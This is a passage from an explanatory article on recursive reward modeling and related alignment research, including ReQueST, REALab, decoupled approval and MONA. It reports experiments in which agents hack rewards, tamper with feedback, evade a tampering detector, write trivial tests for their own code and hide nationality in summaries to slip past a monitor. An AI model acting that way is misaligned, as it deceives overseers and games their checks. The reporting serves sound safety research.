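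The person's share of the work shrinks well before that. Leike's team compared the arrangement to a company in which managers evaluate their staff with the help of other teams. The user instructs the chief executive but can also teach people at every level. They expected users to leave more details to automated systems as they came to trust them. The comparison depends on every employee being very competent, and it is of little help in understanding employees who work well but want something different from what the user wants.

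### The analogy with complexity theory

Leike's team argued that recursive reward modeling could cover a very wide range of tasks. They based this on an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, which they borrowed from earlier work on debate.

In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes some behavior x and the user accepts or rejects it. If φ(x) means that the user accepts x, the agent has to find an x that makes φ(x) true:

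∃x φ(x)

where ∃ means "there exists". A helper adds another letter. In the comments on Vika's announcement of the proposal, Leike gave an example in which one agent proposes a plan x and a second agent names the plan's largest weakness, y. The person decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan on that basis. Let φ(x, y) mean that the plan passes despite y. The planner succeeds if φ(x, y) is true and the critic succeeds if it is false. Against a perfect critic, the planner needs a plan that survives every possible objection:

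∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

where ∀ means "for all".

Suppose a plan has 40 steps and step 27 would ruin it. A person reading all 40 might miss the problem, but if the critic points to step 27, they only have to check that step. If the most serious objection fails, the person can accept the plan without considering the others. Each further layer of helpers adds another "there exists" or "for all". Leike's team noted that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations between the two, and took this as a sign that the method could be very general.

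The alternation confused one commenter, who imagined an agent splitting the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into smaller sums and could not see where "for all" applied. Leike replied that this was a different method, imitating expert reasoning. Recursive reward modeling splits up only the evaluation, and the main agent can do its task in any way.

The analogy also connects the assumption about evaluation to the open problem of whether P equals NP. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which takes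 a computer a moment. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possible groups.

If P and NP are different, some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. Leike's team supported their assumption by citing the wide belief that P and NP differ. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, researchers still generally believed this on December 3, 2026, but the question remained open. OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved that two related classes, VP and VNP, differ, which many experts regarded as a necessary step before resolving P versus NP.

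Even a proof that P and NP differ would provide little support for reward modeling, because it would concern problems where a computer can check a solution with certainty. It would not show whether a person can judge a novel or a business plan more easily than an agent can write one.

Paul Christiano gave another reason the analogy is loose. Finding the action that maximizes an arbitrary reward function is as hard as any problem in NP, and if the reward function can call on a perfect solver for such problems, the task moves up another level of the polynomial hierarchy. But a trained agent does not find the best action at each step. In Leike's example, "for all" holds only if the critic finds the worst weakness. If the critic overlooks step 27 and criticizes step 12 instead, a ruinous plan will pass.

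### Whether errors accumulate

A flawed helper leads to a flawed reward model for the next agent, which then becomes a flawed helper itself. Leike's team called it an important open question whether these mistakes grow from one agent to the next or training can dampen them.

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the answer. Let eₖ be the share of wrong judgments in the training of agent Aₖ. Some are new mistakes, n, and the rest come from errors in the previous agent's help:

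eₖ = n + c × eₖ₋₁

where c measures how strongly the earlier errors carry over. With n at 2 percent and no helper for the first agent, the share of wrong judgments develops as follows:

| Carry-over c | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 5% | 9.5% | 16.3% | 26.4% |

If c is below 1, the errors never exceed n / (1 − c), which is 4 percent in the top row, no matter how many agents follow. If c is 1 or more, the errors keep growing until the judgments are useless.

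Leike's team suggested reducing errors by using several agents for the same job and by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. Using several agents helps only if they make different mistakes. The team also suggested that the agents could all share parameters or be copies of one agent, which would make different mistakes less likely.

The Atari results give reason to worry that c is high, because an agent can turn a rare error in its reward model into a large part of its behavior, as one did with the spiders in Hero. If such an agent served as a helper, that behavior could affect many of the judgments used to train the next agent.

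Leike's team argued that if reward modeling produces aligned agents and errors stay bounded, every agent in the sequence is aligned. Their argument resembles mathematical induction, in which a mathematician proves a statement for every positive whole number by showing that it holds for 1 and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. Here, the user trains an aligned A₁ without help, then trains each later aligned agent with help from the aligned agent before it.

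The argument fails at the start if ordinary reward modeling does not reliably produce an aligned agent even on a task people can judge, and the Atari results leave in doubt whether it does. The step from one agent to the next fails if the list of things to check is incomplete, if the helper meets kinds of work it never saw in training, or if each agent is slightly less aligned than the last. That step must also hold at every level, even though the person understands less of the work each time. Leike's team suggested training all the agents together in practice, so that each helper learns on the kind of work it will have to judge. This would address the problem of unfamiliar work but not the others.

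In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Leike said that recursive reward modeling was still only an idea and that his team had not done much work on how errors accumulate. Good test tasks were hard to find, because they had to be too difficult for people to judge directly but easy enough for the agents of the time. He considered chess with an amateur as the judge, where a helper could color the squares under attack to make checkmate much easier to recognize. But machines could already play chess. He also thought researchers could study the effect of slightly wrong labels without building the whole system.

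### How new the idea was

Wei Dai asked in the comments on Vika's post whether the proposal was just part of Christiano's research agenda, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was glad that more resources would go to that agenda but disappointed that DeepMind did not seem to be working on a separate approach that might succeed if Christiano's failed.

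Leike answered, "I'm not entirely sure." When his team developed the idea, they had understood Christiano's method, amplification, as something quite different, the imitation of expert reasoning. Leike now thought "amplification" covered recursive reward modeling, debate and even AlphaGo, and wrote that it wasn't obvious what the term excluded.

Christiano replied that iterated amplification is a general framework with two parts. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and assigning copies of the agent to them. Distillation trains a new, efficient agent to match the result, and the cycle repeats with that agent. Recursive reward modeling fits this description because the user and helpers together form the amplified judge, and reward modeling serves as distillation. As Christiano understood it, the DeepMind team had reached the method "mostly independently".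 The 2018 paper described it as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning.

That resolves the question of credit, but not Dai's concern about having a separate approach. Christiano did not count debate as an instance of iterated amplification, but he and Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate, thought the two methods would probably either both work or both fail. If recursive reward modeling depends on the same things, all three could fail together. Leike saw a difference in emphasis, since his team wanted to train agents that act in the world, while much of the work on the other methods concerned systems that answer questions.

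### Tests with human evaluators

OpenAI ran the first large test, and both Leike and Christiano took part. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The model summarized short sections, then summarized those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. People gave demonstrations and comparisons at each stage. They could judge a higher-level summary quickly because they read the lower-level summaries it was based on instead of the book.

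The final summaries were mostly sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5 percent of books. The experiment showed that people can train a model on a task they don't have time to judge directly. It also showed how errors can pass from lower-level summaries into higher-level ones, because a judge who reads only the lower-level summaries can't notice what they left out or got wrong. But the experiment tested only part of Leike's scheme. Splitting up the book determined how the model wrote its summaries as well as how people judged them, and someone willing to read the whole book could still have judged the final summary without help.

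A second OpenAI study came closer to the plan-and-weakness example. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write criticisms of summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. The criticisms also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, which is encouraging because the helpers have to improve along with the agents they criticize.

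However, Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models detected flaws that they could not or did not describe. Christiano's comment would lead one to expect this gap. A critic may improve a person's judgment on average but still not point out the worst weakness.

Google DeepMind now calls this area amplified oversight, which means combining people and AI to supervise AI systems, even those that surpass human experts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped people check the factual accuracy of AI-written text more accurately. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and an explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Using the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating otherwise also worked better than using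 either alone.

In the simple model above, a helper that gives its verdict raises c, because the person is more likely to copy its mistakes. If the helper gives evidence instead, the person has a chance to catch those mistakes, but this advantage will shrink on harder tasks if people can no longer understand the evidence.

### Is evaluation easier than production?

The tests with summaries and facts used material that people could check with enough time. Research is harder to check, but it matters because both Leike's 2018 examples and his later plans included agents that do research. Leike's team argued that research results are often much easier to judge than to produce, because peer reviewers judge them routinely.

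*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals for each research question. Four experienced researchers rated the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident and the two ratings differed by at least two points. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

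The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree on 77 percent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. This implies that it judged only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs correctly. Those 18 pairs are a tiny sample, but they are more relevant to reward modeling, where the judge usually compares attempts at the same task. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in these pairs the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question.

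The human results also cast doubt on the assumption. Before discussion, the researchers' ratings agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, and counting only confident judgments, they agreed 68 percent of the time, and the two-point gap raised agreement further. Some of the early disagreement came from people misreading a proposal, which a good helper could prevent, but some was about whether a technique would work. If experts disagree this much, it is unclear what a reward model trained on their labels would learn.

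These results do not show that evaluation is harder than production:

- The researchers judged plans, while the 2018 assumption concerns outcomes. Predicting whether a study will be worthwhile is harder than judging it once the results are in.
- A model that can write a proposal cannot necessarily write a good one. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six language models write over 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches, so they are weak at producing research ideas too.
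- The models answered alone, whereas the researchers had discussed the proposals before giving their final ratings. The comparison therefore favors the people.
- With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

TASTE is stronger evidence about the helpers than about the assumption. Someone who used one of these models in 2026 to help choose between two safety proposals would have received advice barely better than chance.

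Models do much better when experiments can show whether their ideas work. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate agent carried out. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

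This combination is a problem for recursive reward modeling, because agents guided by measurable results may learn to produce expert-level research before any helper can judge the parts that can't be measured. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly for safety, since on tasks that are hard to supervise, people can misjudge an automated researcher's work and miss its errors. Leike's team designed recursive reward modeling for those tasks.

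## Later experiments on parts of the proposal

Researchers have only partly tested recursive reward modeling, but DeepMind researchers and their collaborators built complete systems around several other ideas from the 2018 proposal. One was off-policy feedback, which is feedback on behavior that has not occurred.

### Feedback on imagined behavior

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that collects this feedback before the agent acts. Legg and Leike were among the authors. The method has four steps:

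1. A program explores the environment at random, and a neural network learns from the recordings to predict what each action leads to. This network serves as a simulator.
2. The system uses the simulator to compose imaginary sequences of behavior.
3. The user labels every step of a sequence as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average serves as the reward model.
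4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the user is satisfied with the reward model. Only then does the agent act in the environment, planning ahead with the simulator.

To compose a sequence τ, the system maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how informative the user's labels would be, p is the probability of the sequence according to the simulator, and λ sets how realistic the sequence has to be. Reddy's group used four versions of J. They favor sequences on which the four networks disagree, sequences with a high predicted reward, sequences with a low predicted reward, and sequences unlike any the user has labeled.

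Sequences with a high predicted reward show what an agent would exploit. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map. The first labeled examples moved up and to the right from the lower left corner, and the reward model extrapolated that going past the goal was also good. The system therefore generated sequences that ended in the upper right corner. The user labeled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent had acted on it.

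The map also contained a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training, but in the final test it started nearby and had to go around it. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained on labels of real behavior, as in 2017, detected none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

The map test was unusually favorable to ReQueST. The researchers chose the starting positions so that ordinary feedback would miss the trap. They also programmed the rules of movement into the simulator. Each imaginary sequence was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, so the user was in effect labeling points. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST had no advantage over ordinary feedback.

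A car-racing game was a harder test because the simulator had to learn to predict images. ReQueST again did better than ordinary feedback, which rarely produced examples of the car leaving the road. Sequences with a low predicted reward helped most because they showed the car driving off the road as quickly as possible. But the most informative sequences were hard to interpret, so the researchers allowed only those that were possible according to the simulator. In all these tests, the "user" was a program that knew the true reward, so strange images could not confuse it.

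### The same method with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested whether ReQueST works with real people and more complex images. Matthew Rahtz, the first author, had earlier rebuilt the 2017 system as a side project. The agent moved through a 3D arena and collected three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge, and in the other it could bump into two blocks that controlled its reward.

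Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere but avoid the danger. The simulator was trained on their 15,000 recordings. One contractor then spent ten hours judging 700 simulated clips. The first 500 showed random behavior, and the other 200 showed behavior with a very high or very low predicted reward.

In the version with the edge, the ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random collected one. A conventional agent trained on the true reward collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors who made mistakes while exploring. When the researchers repeated the training without the recordings of these falls, the final agent was about as safe.

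In the version with the blocks, the conventional agent hardly collected any apples. It pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value for the rest of the episode. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, although it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

These results show that feedback on imagined behavior can work with real people, but that it depends heavily on the simulator. In the simulator, apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colors. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped developers could check an agent before deployment by running it in the simulator for a whole episode, but the simulator was not accurate enough. They ended up choosing the reward model's settings by how well the agent did in the actual arena, which would defeat the purpose in a dangerous task.

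The agent also found a way to hack its reward. The reward model scored one image at a time and gave a higher reward the closer the agent was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stay there. To prevent this, the researchers wrote a rule that gave a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when the agent eats the apple. The agent sometimes got the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away, and then looking back to start again, much like the agent in Hero that repeatedly shot at a spider and turned aside.

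Some dangers also give no warning. Rahtz's group gave the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor. There are hardly any intermediate situations between holding the cup safely and breaking it, so contractors could not record near misses to train the simulator. The method also assumes that people recognize danger when they see it, an assumption that may fail if an agent finds a subtle way to tamper with its feedback.

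### Reward sketches and examples of finished tasks

The contractor who judged the imaginary clips drew a curve for each one rather than comparing them. The contractor moved through the clip with a mouse, and the height of the curve showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. The height was zero if no apple was in view, rose as the agent approached one, and dropped to the minimum if the agent came too close to the edge or a block.

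This technique, reward sketching, came from DeepMind's work on real robots. In *Scaling Data-Driven Robotics with Reward Sketching and Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cabi and colleagues had people sketch the progress of a robot arm in recordings of tasks such as stacking blocks. A reward model trained on the sketches assigned rewards to a large archive of recordings, including some of other tasks. The agent learned from this archive without moving the arm, which helps because a real robot cannot practice faster than real time.

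A sketch gives much more information than a choice between two clips. In the apple task, 700 sketches gave about 25,000 reward values, though the values for neighboring images are too similar to count as independent data. When the contractors instead labeled steps only as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to collect one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so there were very few good steps to learn from.

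But sketching brings back the inconsistent scores that comparisons were meant to avoid. The apple agent's bonus depended on exact reward values, and these varied from sketch to sketch because distances in the blurry clips were hard to judge.

People can also provide examples of the finished task. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, including Leike, tried this in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), which tested the proposal's idea of communicating with agents in words. Their agent followed written instructions for arranging colored shapes on a grid. The training data paired each instruction with example grids that satisfied it. A reward model learned to distinguish these examples from the agent's own grids, and the agent earned reward when the model classified its grid as an example.

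This gives the reward model fresh data on the agent's latest behavior without an annotator. But a good agent produces correct grids, and the reward model would learn to reject them, so Bahdanau and colleagues left out the agent's highest-rated grids when they trained the reward model. Their method worked in a small artificial world with simple instructions. An example of a finished task shows only the result, so it can't teach an agent to avoid causing damage along the way.

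### A simulation in which agents can tamper with feedback

The blocks in the apple arena came from REALab, a platform that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to study reward tampering. Ordinary simulations rule out tampering because the reward reaches the learning algorithm through a channel that no action in the game can affect.

REALab has no such channel. The simulation stores each reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent learns from whatever distance it reads. Moving one block corrupts the reward for a single step, while moving the other corrupts all rewards until the end of the episode. The researchers keep a separate record of the true reward to measure how well the agent does the task.

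Kumar and colleagues meant the blocks to stand for any feedback that an agent can influence, including a person's opinion. Their example was a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the assistant's ratings go up. The user might not have agreed to this beforehand.

### Asking about an action the agent does not take

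*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy for tampering and tested it in REALab. The method replaces ordinary reward with a supervisor's approval, a rating of how good an action is given its long-term consequences. The agent maximizes only the approval for its current action, so it has no reason to set up a chance to tamper later, but it may still tamper if a single action is enough.

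To remove this remaining incentive, the agent asks about a different action from the one it takes:

1. The policy makes two independent random choices, one for the action to take and one for the action to ask about.
2. The agent takes the first action, which may move the blocks.
3. The supervisor rates the second action, and the agent reads the rating from the blocks, including any error caused by moving them.
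4. The learning algorithm changes the probability of the second action according to this rating.

Suppose the agent can either collect an apple, which the supervisor rates 1, or push a block, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating the agent reads. If it asks about the action it takes, it reads 1 for collecting and 10 for pushing, and learns to push. If it asks about an independently chosen action and does each half of the time, it reads the following ratings:

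| Action it asks about | Rating if it collects | Rating if it pushes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Pushing | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Pushing raises both averages by 5, so collecting is still ahead by 1, as in the supervisor's true ratings. The lead stays at 1 however often the agent pushes, because if it pushes with probability q, the averages are 1 + 10q and 10q.

Uesato and colleagues proved the general result for policy gradient methods. Let δ(k) be the true rating of the action k that the agent asks about, c the error from tampering, and π(k) the probability that the policy chooses k. The average update is

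E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

where E means the average and ∇log π(k) is the direction in which to change the policy to make k more likely. The right side can separate c from k because the agent chose the two actions independently. The last factor is zero, since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and making one more likely makes others less likely. Only the term with the true ratings remains.

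The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Suppose instead that pushing the block adds 10 only when the agent asks about pushing. If the agent pushes a fraction q of the time, the average rating is 10q for pushing and 1 for collecting, so the agent learns to tamper if it already pushes more than 10 percent of the time. An assistant that persuades its user that persuasion is good would be a similar case. Uesato's group acknowledged that their assumption is too strong for many real situations, but suspected that the method would still work if such actions were rare enough at the start.

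In the main experiment, the agent collected small apples and then unlocked a door to reach a large one. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading from the blocks was ever off by more than 10:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
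| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separate action, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward through a protected channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a protected channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate presumably reflects accidental bumps. The best approval agent matched that rate. Replacing long-term reward with approval produced most of the improvement, and asking about a separate action reduced tampering further.

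Penalizing a known exploit can lead an agent to find a version that escapes the penalty, as happened with the tampering detector. The detector missed no episodes with tampering when tested on a previously unseen ordinary agent. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes tampered without setting it off.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network from an agent that had already learned the task with a protected reward. The experiments therefore show how the incentives work but don't test whether people could give such ratings. To do so, a person would have to predict an action's long-term consequences without seeing it taken. The agents also needed about 100 million steps of experience, far more than anyone could rate individually.

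### MONA: approval without foresight by the agent

In 2018, Leike's team decided against myopic agents because such agents leave long-term foresight to the user. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind accepted this drawback in *MONA* (2025), which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

An ordinary agent chooses actions that lead to a high total reward over the whole task. A MONA agent learns only from the reward for its current step plus an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

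The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps earn a high reward together but not separately. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings, two of them with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first setting, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the same ratings, MONA received a lower measured reward but produced better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer and should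 write incorrect solutions, so its starting behavior was somewhat artificial.

In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's expenses as a very low burden, but said that an English teacher with the same income and expenses had "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

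In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favored mentioning nationality, but the ordinary model still used the hidden code. They thought this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The monitor therefore may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead did so, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably. Agents that looked a few steps further performed well again without blocking the camera, but those that looked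 too far ahead went back to blocking it.

#### What MONA costs

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training. In the first two settings, this did no real harm, because the missing reward came from behavior that nobody wanted. MONA would lose useful performance in tasks where an agent could find a good strategy that its overseer does not understand. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because experts would not have approved of it in advance. None of the three settings contained such a strategy, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much useful performance MONA would lose.

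An agent trained on an overseer's approval is not necessarily limited to the overseer's own level of skill. Farquhar's group proved that if the approval for a step equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, an agent that maximizes this approval does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose a better action than the expert would. The result requires accurate approval, which may be hard to get, as the disagreements among the researchers in TASTE suggest.

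MONA departs substantially from the 2018 proposal, because the overseer has to judge steps before seeing their results. Farquhar's group showed why they required this by testing a version of the loan task that based approval on outcomes. After each summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The model went back to using the hidden code, because a summary that revealed the nationality led to better decisions.

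MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, since the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step. A chatbot can flatter its user in one reply, and a programming model can write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar's group considered monitoring sufficient for the systems of 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them. They intended it for later systems whose reward hacking people might be unable to detect.

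#### A follow-up with learned approval

The camera experiment used exact approval computed from the intended behavior. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with a learned model, as any practical system would have to:

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
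| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that DeepMind had released, and the third from a new run. The agent with learned approval did not hack its reward, but it rarely did the task either. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to do anything well, including hacking. Heath acknowledged this and called the runs pilots.

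The learned approval was also calculated as the difference between the predicted probabilities of intended behavior and hacking, so someone had to identify examples of hacking to train it. MONA should not need such examples, because its main attraction is that it can prevent hacking that the overseer does not recognize. It is not yet known whether a learned approval model can do this.

### From Atari games to language models

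The 2017 method had its greatest influence on language models, with annotators comparing written answers instead of clips. OpenAI researchers, including Christiano and Amodei, applied it to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT to follow users' instructions. For DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues described in *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (2022), people chose the best of several replies and also tried to make the chatbot break one of 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. Separate reward models learned from the choices and the rule violations. After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule still succeeded 8 percent of the time. For mathematics and programming, developers have since turned to rewards that a program can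 check, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it avoided learned reward models for such reasoning tasks because the model could learn to exploit them during large-scale training, but it still used them to make the model helpful and harmless. In 2026 researchers still use learned reward models where no program can check the answer, as Baldo and colleagues did for counseling and creative writing. Automatic checks can also fail, as when Gemini wrote trivial tests for its own code.
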